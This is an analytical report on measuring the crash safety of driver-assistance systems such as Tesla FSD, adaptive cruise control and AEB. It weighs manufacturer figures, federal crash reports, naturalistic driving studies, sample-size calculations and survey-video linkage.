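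In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, raises further objections to similar figures that Tesla published in November 2025. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A very severe crash may also destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman concludes that we learn "nothing useful" from the figures. This conclusion is too harsh for the later data, which separate four types of road and which Tesla audited with the Dutch vehicle regulator. Those data are a good reason to test FSD properly, but they do not show that it halves crashes.

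The European results are much less informative. The electric-car site zecar reports that Tesla recorded no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometers (about 26 million miles) with FSD between April and July 2026. With no collisions in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is roughly 3 ÷ 26, or 0.115 per million miles, almost the same as FSD's highway rate for major collisions in North America.

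### Comparisons with the average car

Tesla's most dramatic claims compare FSD with the average American vehicle. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), the company put the US average at one major collision every 660,000 miles, and the figure for Teslas driven manually with active safety features at one every 2.2 million. Even without FSD, those Teslas went 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, and comparing FSD with the US average credits FSD with that difference too.

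Part of the difference comes from vehicle age, since the average American car is more than 12 years old and cars that old often lack AEB. Tesla also uses different definitions for the two figures. Its US average counts crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. As Koopman points out, that includes crashes in which no airbag deployed, which Tesla leaves out of its own count of major collisions.

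Another claim, that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers, relied on a more mismatched comparison. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with all US crashes, including minor ones.

The closest recent evidence that does not come from a single manufacturer is the 2025 PARTS result for lane centering, but that study did not measure the effect of partial automation separately.

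### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021, a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA. These reports show that the system was in use around the time of the crash, which police reports usually do not. But the order does not collect the miles driven with the system on, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

For example, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. If Tesla drivers covered 20 million miles a day with the systems on, roughly the pace that Drive Tesla Canada reported for FSD in early 2026, the rate would be 0.38 crashes per million miles. At 40 million miles a day, it would be 0.19. The crash rate could therefore have risen or fallen in a month with a record number of crashes, depending on how many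 miles people drove with the systems on.

Even with the right mileage, the comparison would not be fair, because the order does not cover crashes in the same cars with the systems off, and its reporting rules differ from those for police data. NHTSA researcher Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, used reports filed under the same order on more highly automated vehicles and stated that "no safety claims are being made".

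Average crash rates can also mislead readers when the mix of roads changes. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that airbag crashes in the federal data rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Even if the crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, that shift would have raised FSD's average crash rate by about 7%.

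In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims and urged it to strengthen the reporting requirements, according to Carscoops. The most useful addition would be mileage with each system on and off, by type of road. Outsiders could then calculate the rates for every manufacturer, but they would still need to know who was driving and in what conditions.

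## What naturalistic driving studies add and how large they must be

Naturalistic driving studies film ordinary trips with no experimenter in the car. They show what road the driver was on, where the driver was looking and whether a driver-assistance system was on. Police reports seldom record where the driver was looking or whether a system was on, and few drivers could recall either for a year of trips. The method suits systems that drivers switch on and off, but the studies so far have been far too small to measure an effect on crashes.

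### From recruitment to coded video

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a Virginia Tech report for the AAA Foundation, analyzed two naturalistic driving studies from the Washington, D.C., area. In one, 50 commuters drove their own cars for about a year, and the analysis used 30 of them. Participants received $300 a month and no training. In the other, 120 people, most of whom had little or no experience with these systems, each borrowed a car for four weeks after about an hour and a half of instruction.

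Six cameras filmed the road ahead, the view behind, the driver's face, the hands, the pedals and the instrument panel. Other equipment logged speed, acceleration, braking, lane position and location.

The two studies recorded about 19,600 hours of driving, too much for anyone to watch, so software searched the data for hard braking, swerving, sharp sideways acceleration and short times to collision (the time until the car would hit the one ahead if neither changed speed). Trained analysts then watched each flagged clip and decided whether it showed a safety-critical event, which in these studies meant a crash or a near-crash, where someone braked or swerved to avoid a crash. The search can miss a danger that nobody reacted to, such as a car drifting past a cyclist whom neither the driver nor the sensors noticed.

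Analysts also coded clips of ordinary driving, because a count of distracted drivers in near-crashes means little unless we know how often drivers are distracted the rest of the time. For each clip, they recorded the weather, traffic, road type, what the driver was doing and where the driver looked. They had to reach 90% agreement with an expert's coding before working alone.

### Which system was on

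Dunn and colleagues could not read system status directly from most of the cars, so they trained an image-recognition program to identify the icons on the instrument panel. The program worked badly on some car models, and glare often hid the icons. Mainly for this reason, they left out 20 of the 50 commuters. They still could not determine the status for 12 of the 159 events in the remaining cars in the year-long study, or for 17 of the 71 events in the borrowed cars.

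A correct reading can still mislead, because drivers often switch a system off in the middle of an emergency. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips in which 364 drivers took over from an assistance system. They studied 6,206 of these in detail, leaving out takeovers for planned maneuvers such as turns. In 65.6% of the takeovers in which drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged.

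In 2,031 of the clips, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving. A researcher who recorded the system's status at the most dangerous moment would therefore count many of these conflicts as manual driving, although they began with the system on. It is safer to record the status over a fixed period before the event and to report how the result changes with the length of that period.

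### Comparing drivers with themselves

Unlike most crash studies, a naturalistic study can compare the same person's driving with the system on and off, so lasting differences between drivers, such as age, eyesight and general caution, do not affect the comparison.

For the year-long study, Dunn and colleagues paired 10-second clips of the same driver, one with a system on and one with that system available but off. The clips in each pair also had to match on weekday or weekend, time of day, and speed to within 5 mph. This produced 200 pairs for ACC and lane keeping together, 133 for ACC alone and 71 for lane keeping alone. The researchers took at most one clip from any trip so that a single sleepy drive could not dominate the results.

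The pairs did not match on traffic, weather or type of road. A car can travel at 55 mph on an empty freeway or on a busy one where everyone is about to brake, and drivers in both studies were more likely to use assistance when traffic flowed freely. Drivers also choose when to use a system for reasons cameras cannot record. A driver may turn on lane centering because they want to answer a message. The video would then show more phone use with the system on, even if they would have picked up the phone anyway.

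People who volunteer to be filmed for a year may also differ from other drivers, and the cameras may change how they drive at first. In the year-long study, 22 of the 30 drivers were men. The cars were from model years 2014 to 2017, and several had lane keeping that corrected the steering only when the car drifted. Dunn and colleagues grouped these systems with lane centering.

### Events with assistance on and off

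Neither study found clear evidence that assistance changes the rate of safety-critical events:

| | Own cars, one year | Borrowed cars, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 120 |
| Miles | 359,155 | 217,207 |
| Crashes | 4 | 5 |
| Near-crashes | 155 | 66 |
| Events with assistance on | 45 | 24 |
| Events with assistance off | 102 | 30 |
| Events per 1,000 minutes, on | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Events per 1,000 minutes, off | 0.19 | 0.10 |

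The difference was statistically significant for the borrowed cars, though only just (p = 0.04), but not for people in their own cars. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the original analysis of the borrowed-car data, found no relationship between event rates and which systems were on.

The apparent doubling in the borrowed cars is weak evidence of harm because it is unknown whether assistance was on during 17 of the events. The ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.3 if assistance was off in all 17, and rise to 3.5 if it was on in all of them.

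Whether events are counted per minute or per mile matters even more. The event rates did not use the matched clips, so the minutes with assistance off include slow city streets. The borrowed cars averaged 31 mph overall. If they averaged 55 mph with assistance on, they must have averaged about 22 mph with it off, and they would have had about 17% fewer events per mile with assistance on. Neither the per-minute nor the per-mile comparison is fair, because freeways also have fewer conflicts per mile. A fair comparison would require similar roads and traffic, but 54 events are too few to divide that way.

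Kim, Song and Doerzaph (2020), in *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences*, analyzed 44 of the 50 drivers in the year-long study. They found 235 safety-critical events, of which 47 involved assistance. According to Dunn and colleagues, assistance was on for about 24% of driving time, so we would expect about 56 of the events to involve it if it made no difference. This implies a rate about 20% lower with assistance on than off, whereas the counts from Dunn and colleagues give a rate 41% higher. Dunn and colleagues' 30 drivers are probably among the 44, so the two results come largely from the same recordings.

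The 24% figure describes only the 30 drivers, which may explain part of the conflict. Those 30 drivers had 45 events with assistance, while 44 drivers had only 47, so the analysts may also have coded system status differently. Kim and colleagues checked the system status in every event by watching the video.

All seven crashes that Kim and colleagues identified happened in manual driving. This sounds impressive, but if assistance was on for 24% of the time and had no effect, the probability of all seven happening without it would be

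0.76⁷ ≈ 0.15

or about one in seven. Kim and colleagues also write that in 41 of the 47 events the systems helped to prevent a collision, or at least did no harm. Only 14 of those 41 involved a warning or an intervention. In another 20 the driver had switched the system off, and in 7 it was not designed to handle the danger.

The details of those 20 events are more informative than any of the rates. In every one, another vehicle, usually a slower one, was cutting in ahead, and the driver turned off adaptive cruise control (ACC) to deal with it. In six other events, the system should have responded but neither acted nor gave a warning. An engineer could use these 26 events to design a test, but a crash database would contain none of them because none ended in a crash, and a survey could not show what the car had done.

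### Are drivers more distracted?

Distraction is common enough to measure in a small study. In the year-long study, drivers were doing something besides driving in 58% of clips with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping both on, and in 47% of the matching clips with both off. Their eyes were off the road for an average of 2.0 seconds out of 10 with the systems on, compared with 1.3 seconds with them off.

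By contrast, drivers of the borrowed cars were doing a secondary task less often with both systems on (60% of clips) than with neither (69%). Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers go through a cautious "novelty" phase before they begin to rely on a system too much. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in training, in who owned the car and in how the researchers chose the clips. The clips from the borrowed cars did not come in matched pairs.

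To see behavior change over time, researchers have to follow the same people. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, an IIHS study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each. Software updates changed the car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, during the project, so the researchers analyzed three groups separately. The table gives the share of freeway driving time in which people were handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects:

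| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, after the first update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B fit the pattern of a cautious start followed by growing confidence. Group C was distracted from the beginning. It had better software, but it also had different training that emphasized the system's benefits, so the cause is unclear.

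Some of these results come from very little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% represents about nine minutes of activity in a total of 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one person eating for several minutes could account for much of it.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel, and if they ignored the reminders, the alerts grew stronger until the car slowed down and locked them out of the system for the rest of the drive. Over the month, drivers responded faster and let fewer alerts escalate, but they also triggered more first alerts and spent more time looking away and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car alerted them. A carmaker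 that looked only at the falling number of escalated alerts would conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues combined four naturalistic datasets in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (2026). Drivers did secondary tasks significantly more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. This makes it more likely that the borrowed-car result from 2019 was an exception, but the finding may not be independent evidence if the four datasets include the earlier recordings.

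A larger study should help. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech are using recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months, according to the foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025). They plan to compare distraction and drowsiness with partial automation on and off, and to examine the role of both in crashes and near-crashes. They will also check whether drivers turn a system on because they are about to do something else or are getting sleepy. The foundation's project page, dated June 2025, gives the plan but no results.

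### From distraction to crashes

Whether more distraction leads to more crashes depends on how much distraction increases, how dangerous it is while the system is on, and how many crashes the system prevents by itself.

There is good evidence that looking away is dangerous in manual driving. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds in total. They also cite research that found higher crash risk when drivers were texting, dialing or reaching for an object. But a three-second glance that would be dangerous in manual driving may be safe in a car that is holding its lane and following distance. The car may also drive straight at an obstacle that its sensors do not recognize, and then a glance away could be more dangerous than usual.

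Suppose that any secondary task doubles the risk of a crash, with the system on or off. That is probably too high, because many of these tasks are harmless. With the 58% and 47% from the year-long study, the rate ratio from distraction alone would be

(0.58 × 2 + 0.42) ÷ (0.47 × 2 + 0.53) ≈ 1.07

or about 7% more crashes. If the system also prevented about 7% of crashes by keeping a longer gap, the two effects would cancel out. The distraction is real and worth reducing, but it cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more or less safe overall.

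In the year-long study, Dunn and colleagues found a secondary task in 31% of events with assistance on and 46% with it off. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the larger set of recordings, with 51% when assistance was on and 44% when it was off. Both analyses included fewer than 50 events with assistance on, so these differences could easily be due to chance or to how analysts defined a task.

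### How many miles a crash study needs

The number of crashes, not the number of miles or hours of video, determines how precisely a study can measure a crash rate. For a study with equal miles in each group,

baseline crashes needed ≈ 7.84 × (1 + 1/RR) ÷ (ln RR)²

where RR is the rate ratio, ln is the natural logarithm, and baseline crashes are those in the group without the system. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

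For a 20% reduction, RR is 0.8:

7.84 × (1 + 1.25) ÷ 0.0498 ≈ 354

At 2 crashes per million miles, close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, 354 crashes require 177 million miles in each group. Small effects need much larger studies:

| Reduction in crashes | Rate ratio | Baseline crashes needed | Miles per group at 2 crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 49 | 24 million |
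| 30% | 0.7 | 150 | 75 million |
| 20% | 0.8 | 354 | 177 million |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1,491 | 745 million |

Real studies are far smaller than this. MIT's long-running study of vehicle technology covered 122 participants and 511,000 miles, according to Wang and Zhou. The new AAA Foundation project would cover about 4.1 million miles if 230 people each drove 12,000 miles a year for the full 18 months.

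| Study | Miles | Police-reported crashes expected at 2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and colleagues | 8,620 | 0.02 |
| Dunn and colleagues, borrowed cars | 217,207 | 0.4 |
| Dunn and colleagues, own cars | 359,155 | 0.7 |
| MIT study | 511,000 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues, all 50 drivers | 684,931 (estimated) | 1.4 |
| New AAA Foundation project | Up to 4.1 million | 8 |

Even the new project would have about 1% of the 354 million miles needed in total to detect a 20% reduction.

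A study of partial automation would need even more miles, for three reasons. First, drivers use it for less than half their miles. If it is on for a quarter of them, the study needs about 500 million miles in total, or more than 41,000 people driving for a year. Second, crashes are rarer where people use it. Interstates have about 0.7 police-reported crashes per million miles, so an interstate study with equal miles in each group would need about 500 million miles per group. Third, the formula treats crashes as independent, but a few drivers cause more than their share. In the year-long study, five people who had owned their cars for less than three months accounted for a quarter of the events.

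Counting smaller crashes would reduce the number of miles needed. The two studies that Dunn and colleagues analyzed recorded nine crashes in 576,362 miles, or about 16 per million. At that rate, 354 baseline crashes would take about 23 million miles. But the five crashes in the borrowed cars caused no injury or visible damage, and a system could prevent many light bumps without preventing serious crashes.

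### Near-crashes

The same two studies recorded 221 near-crashes, or about 383 per million miles. If near-crashes could replace crashes, a study could detect a 20% reduction with less than a million miles in each group. If assistance were on for a quarter of the driving, the study would need about 2.6 million miles in total, which the new AAA Foundation project could reach.

Near-crashes are useful only if a system changes them in the same proportion as crashes, and distraction could break that link. Suppose that attentive drivers crash in one of every 25 conflicts, but drivers who are using partial automation react later and crash in one of every 15. If the system reduces conflicts by 20%, the rate ratio for crashes is

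(0.8 ÷ 15) ÷ (1 ÷ 25) ≈ 1.33

A study of near-crashes would report that the system made driving safer, even though crashes rose by a third. The numbers are invented, but people worry about this kind of harm with partial automation. Drivers may face fewer emergencies but be less ready for those that remain.

Researchers can partly guard against this by recording how severe each conflict was and how quickly the driver responded. If conflicts of every severity became less common and reaction times stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence of a benefit.

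### Hard braking

Hard braking is even easier to count, because a phone or the car itself can detect it without video. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, tested whether hard braking indicates where crashes happen. It used data from cars running Google's navigation through Android Auto, and compared the rate of hard braking on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia with ten years of police-reported crashes. It adjusted for road type, ramps, number of lanes and bends.

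Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and the relationship was statistically significant. The coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. The model used the logarithm of the braking rate, so if that was the natural logarithm, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap. Researchers would need to know which coefficient applies before they could convert a change in hard braking into a change in crashes.

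The braking data also came from a recent month, while the crash data came from several earlier years. This gap is acceptable for finding badly designed junctions, which stay dangerous for years, and the method seems well suited to finding them. One of the California freeway segments with the most crashes, where two busy freeways exchange traffic within about 100 meters, had a hard-braking rate more than 70 times the average for the state's freeways.

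These results don't validate hard braking as a measure of driver assistance, because the study compared places rather than drivers or systems. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that other researchers proposed for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) fails the first condition because it prevents crashes by braking hard, so a car with good AEB could record more hard braking and have fewer crashes. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) could have the opposite problem if it brakes gently and early in ordinary traffic but leaves the driver to deal with the rare emergency.

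### Data from whole fleets

Carmakers can collect enough miles to count actual crashes. Many new cars send the manufacturer data, which researchers call telematics, that may include speed, braking, airbag deployments and which systems were on. Drive Tesla Canada reported a pace for early 2026 that works out to about 20 million miles a day driven by Tesla's customers with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Teslas driven manually have about 0.5 major collisions per million miles, so recording the 354 baseline crashes would take about 700 million miles. Tesla's customers cover that distance with the system on in about five weeks.

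Fleet data cover so many miles that chance is no longer the main problem, but differences in traffic, weather and drivers remain, as they do in Tesla's published figures. Combining fleet data with naturalistic studies could offset the weaknesses of both. Filming a few hundred drivers could show how much lighter the traffic is when people turn a system on, and how often they switch it off just before a conflict. Analysts could then adjust the fleet's crash rates, as Goodall did for road type with data from an earlier study. They would need access to the fleet data, which carmakers control.

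### Where recordings are needed

Naturalistic driving studies add little to estimates of how many crashes AEB prevents, because crash records already measure this fairly well. The PARTS mileage check covered about 90 billion miles and found 0.22 striking crashes per million miles without AEB. At that rate, a naturalistic study would need about 220 million miles in each group to detect a halving, and no camera study will approach that.

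Recordings would still help researchers study aspects of AEB that crash records don't cover, such as how often a car brakes for no reason. Unlike a file of complaints, a naturalistic study records both the incidents and the miles driven. If unwarranted braking happened once a year per driver, a one-year study of 230 drivers would record about 230 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 13%.

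The case for naturalistic data is strong for ACC and partial automation, because any harm may come from what drivers do while the system is on. In IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), a four-week study of volunteers in two car models, people mostly used the systems on suitable roads, but perhaps too little to have a measurable effect on safety. Cicchino's study of Nissans and BMWs had the same problem. Naturalistic data is needed to show when the system was on and what the driver was doing. Cameras in a few hundred cars can record this, but so few cars will not have enough crashes to settle how the systems affect safety.

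### Linking survey answers to recorded driving

A much smaller study could establish what drivers' feelings of danger indicate. Kim and colleagues came close to this by surveying the drivers after the year of filming. The most common complaint about ACC, mentioned by 23% of participants, was that it did not brake enough when another car cut in. This agreed with the video, where cut-ins were also the most common situation in the events recorded with assistance on.

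After a year in which the whole group had seven crashes, 86% of the drivers answered favorably when asked how effective ACC was at preventing crashes. They could not have observed enough to support that opinion. Kim and colleagues reported the survey and the video separately, so their results do not show whether the drivers who complained were the ones who had the near-crashes.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi Method Approach to Understanding Drivers Experiences and Behavior* also paired surveys with recorded driving. As drivers gained experience, they said they were more comfortable not monitoring the automation closely, and the recordings showed more system warnings. Both are trends across a group, so researchers could learn more by matching each answer to the trip it describes.

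A linked study could recruit about 200 people through vehicle identification numbers, including some who have stopped using a feature. Cameras would record a year of driving in their own cars. On randomly chosen days, participants would leave ACC and partial automation off. Comparing all driving on those days with all driving on other days would remove much of the bias that arises when people choose easy conditions for using these features.

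After a random sample of trips, with and without assistance, drivers would receive a message asking whether anything had made them feel unsafe, and roughly when. Asking about manual trips supplies the comparison that the 2020 survey lacked. The questions should come after the car has parked, because pressing a button while driving would be distracting. Some participants should receive no questions until the end of the study, to check whether being asked makes people more alert.

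Analysts would then review the video around each report, mixed with clips from trips that drivers had not complained about. They should not know which clips are which, or they might find danger where they expect it. For trips with ACC on, the results might look like this invented example:

| | Analysts see a real conflict | Analysts see no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reported feeling unsafe | 60 | 540 |
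| Driver reported nothing | 140 | All other driving |

Here drivers noticed 30% of the real conflicts, and 10% of their reports described one. The other 540 reports might describe abrupt but harmless braking, which a carmaker would still want to fix. If drivers noticed 80% of real conflicts and half of their reports described one, surveys would be much stronger evidence of danger.

The researchers could also test whether drivers who more often feel unsafe also have more conflicts per mile. About 194 drivers would give an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2. Because a driver might have only about one near-crash a year with assistance on, individual counts would be noisy, and doubling the number of drivers would make the test more reliable. Even then, the study would be much smaller than one that counts crashes.

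At the end of the year, every participant should answer the 2020 survey's question about how often each feature compromised their safety. The researchers could then compare the answers with what happened on the road. For parking assist, they would need to count maneuvers instead of miles and review the video of each one, since software that looks for hard braking might miss a slow scrape against a pillar. If the owners who answer "most of the time" have no more conflicts than other owners, a figure like 40.7% measures discomfort. If they have twice as many, the figure is an early warning that a regulator should investigate.
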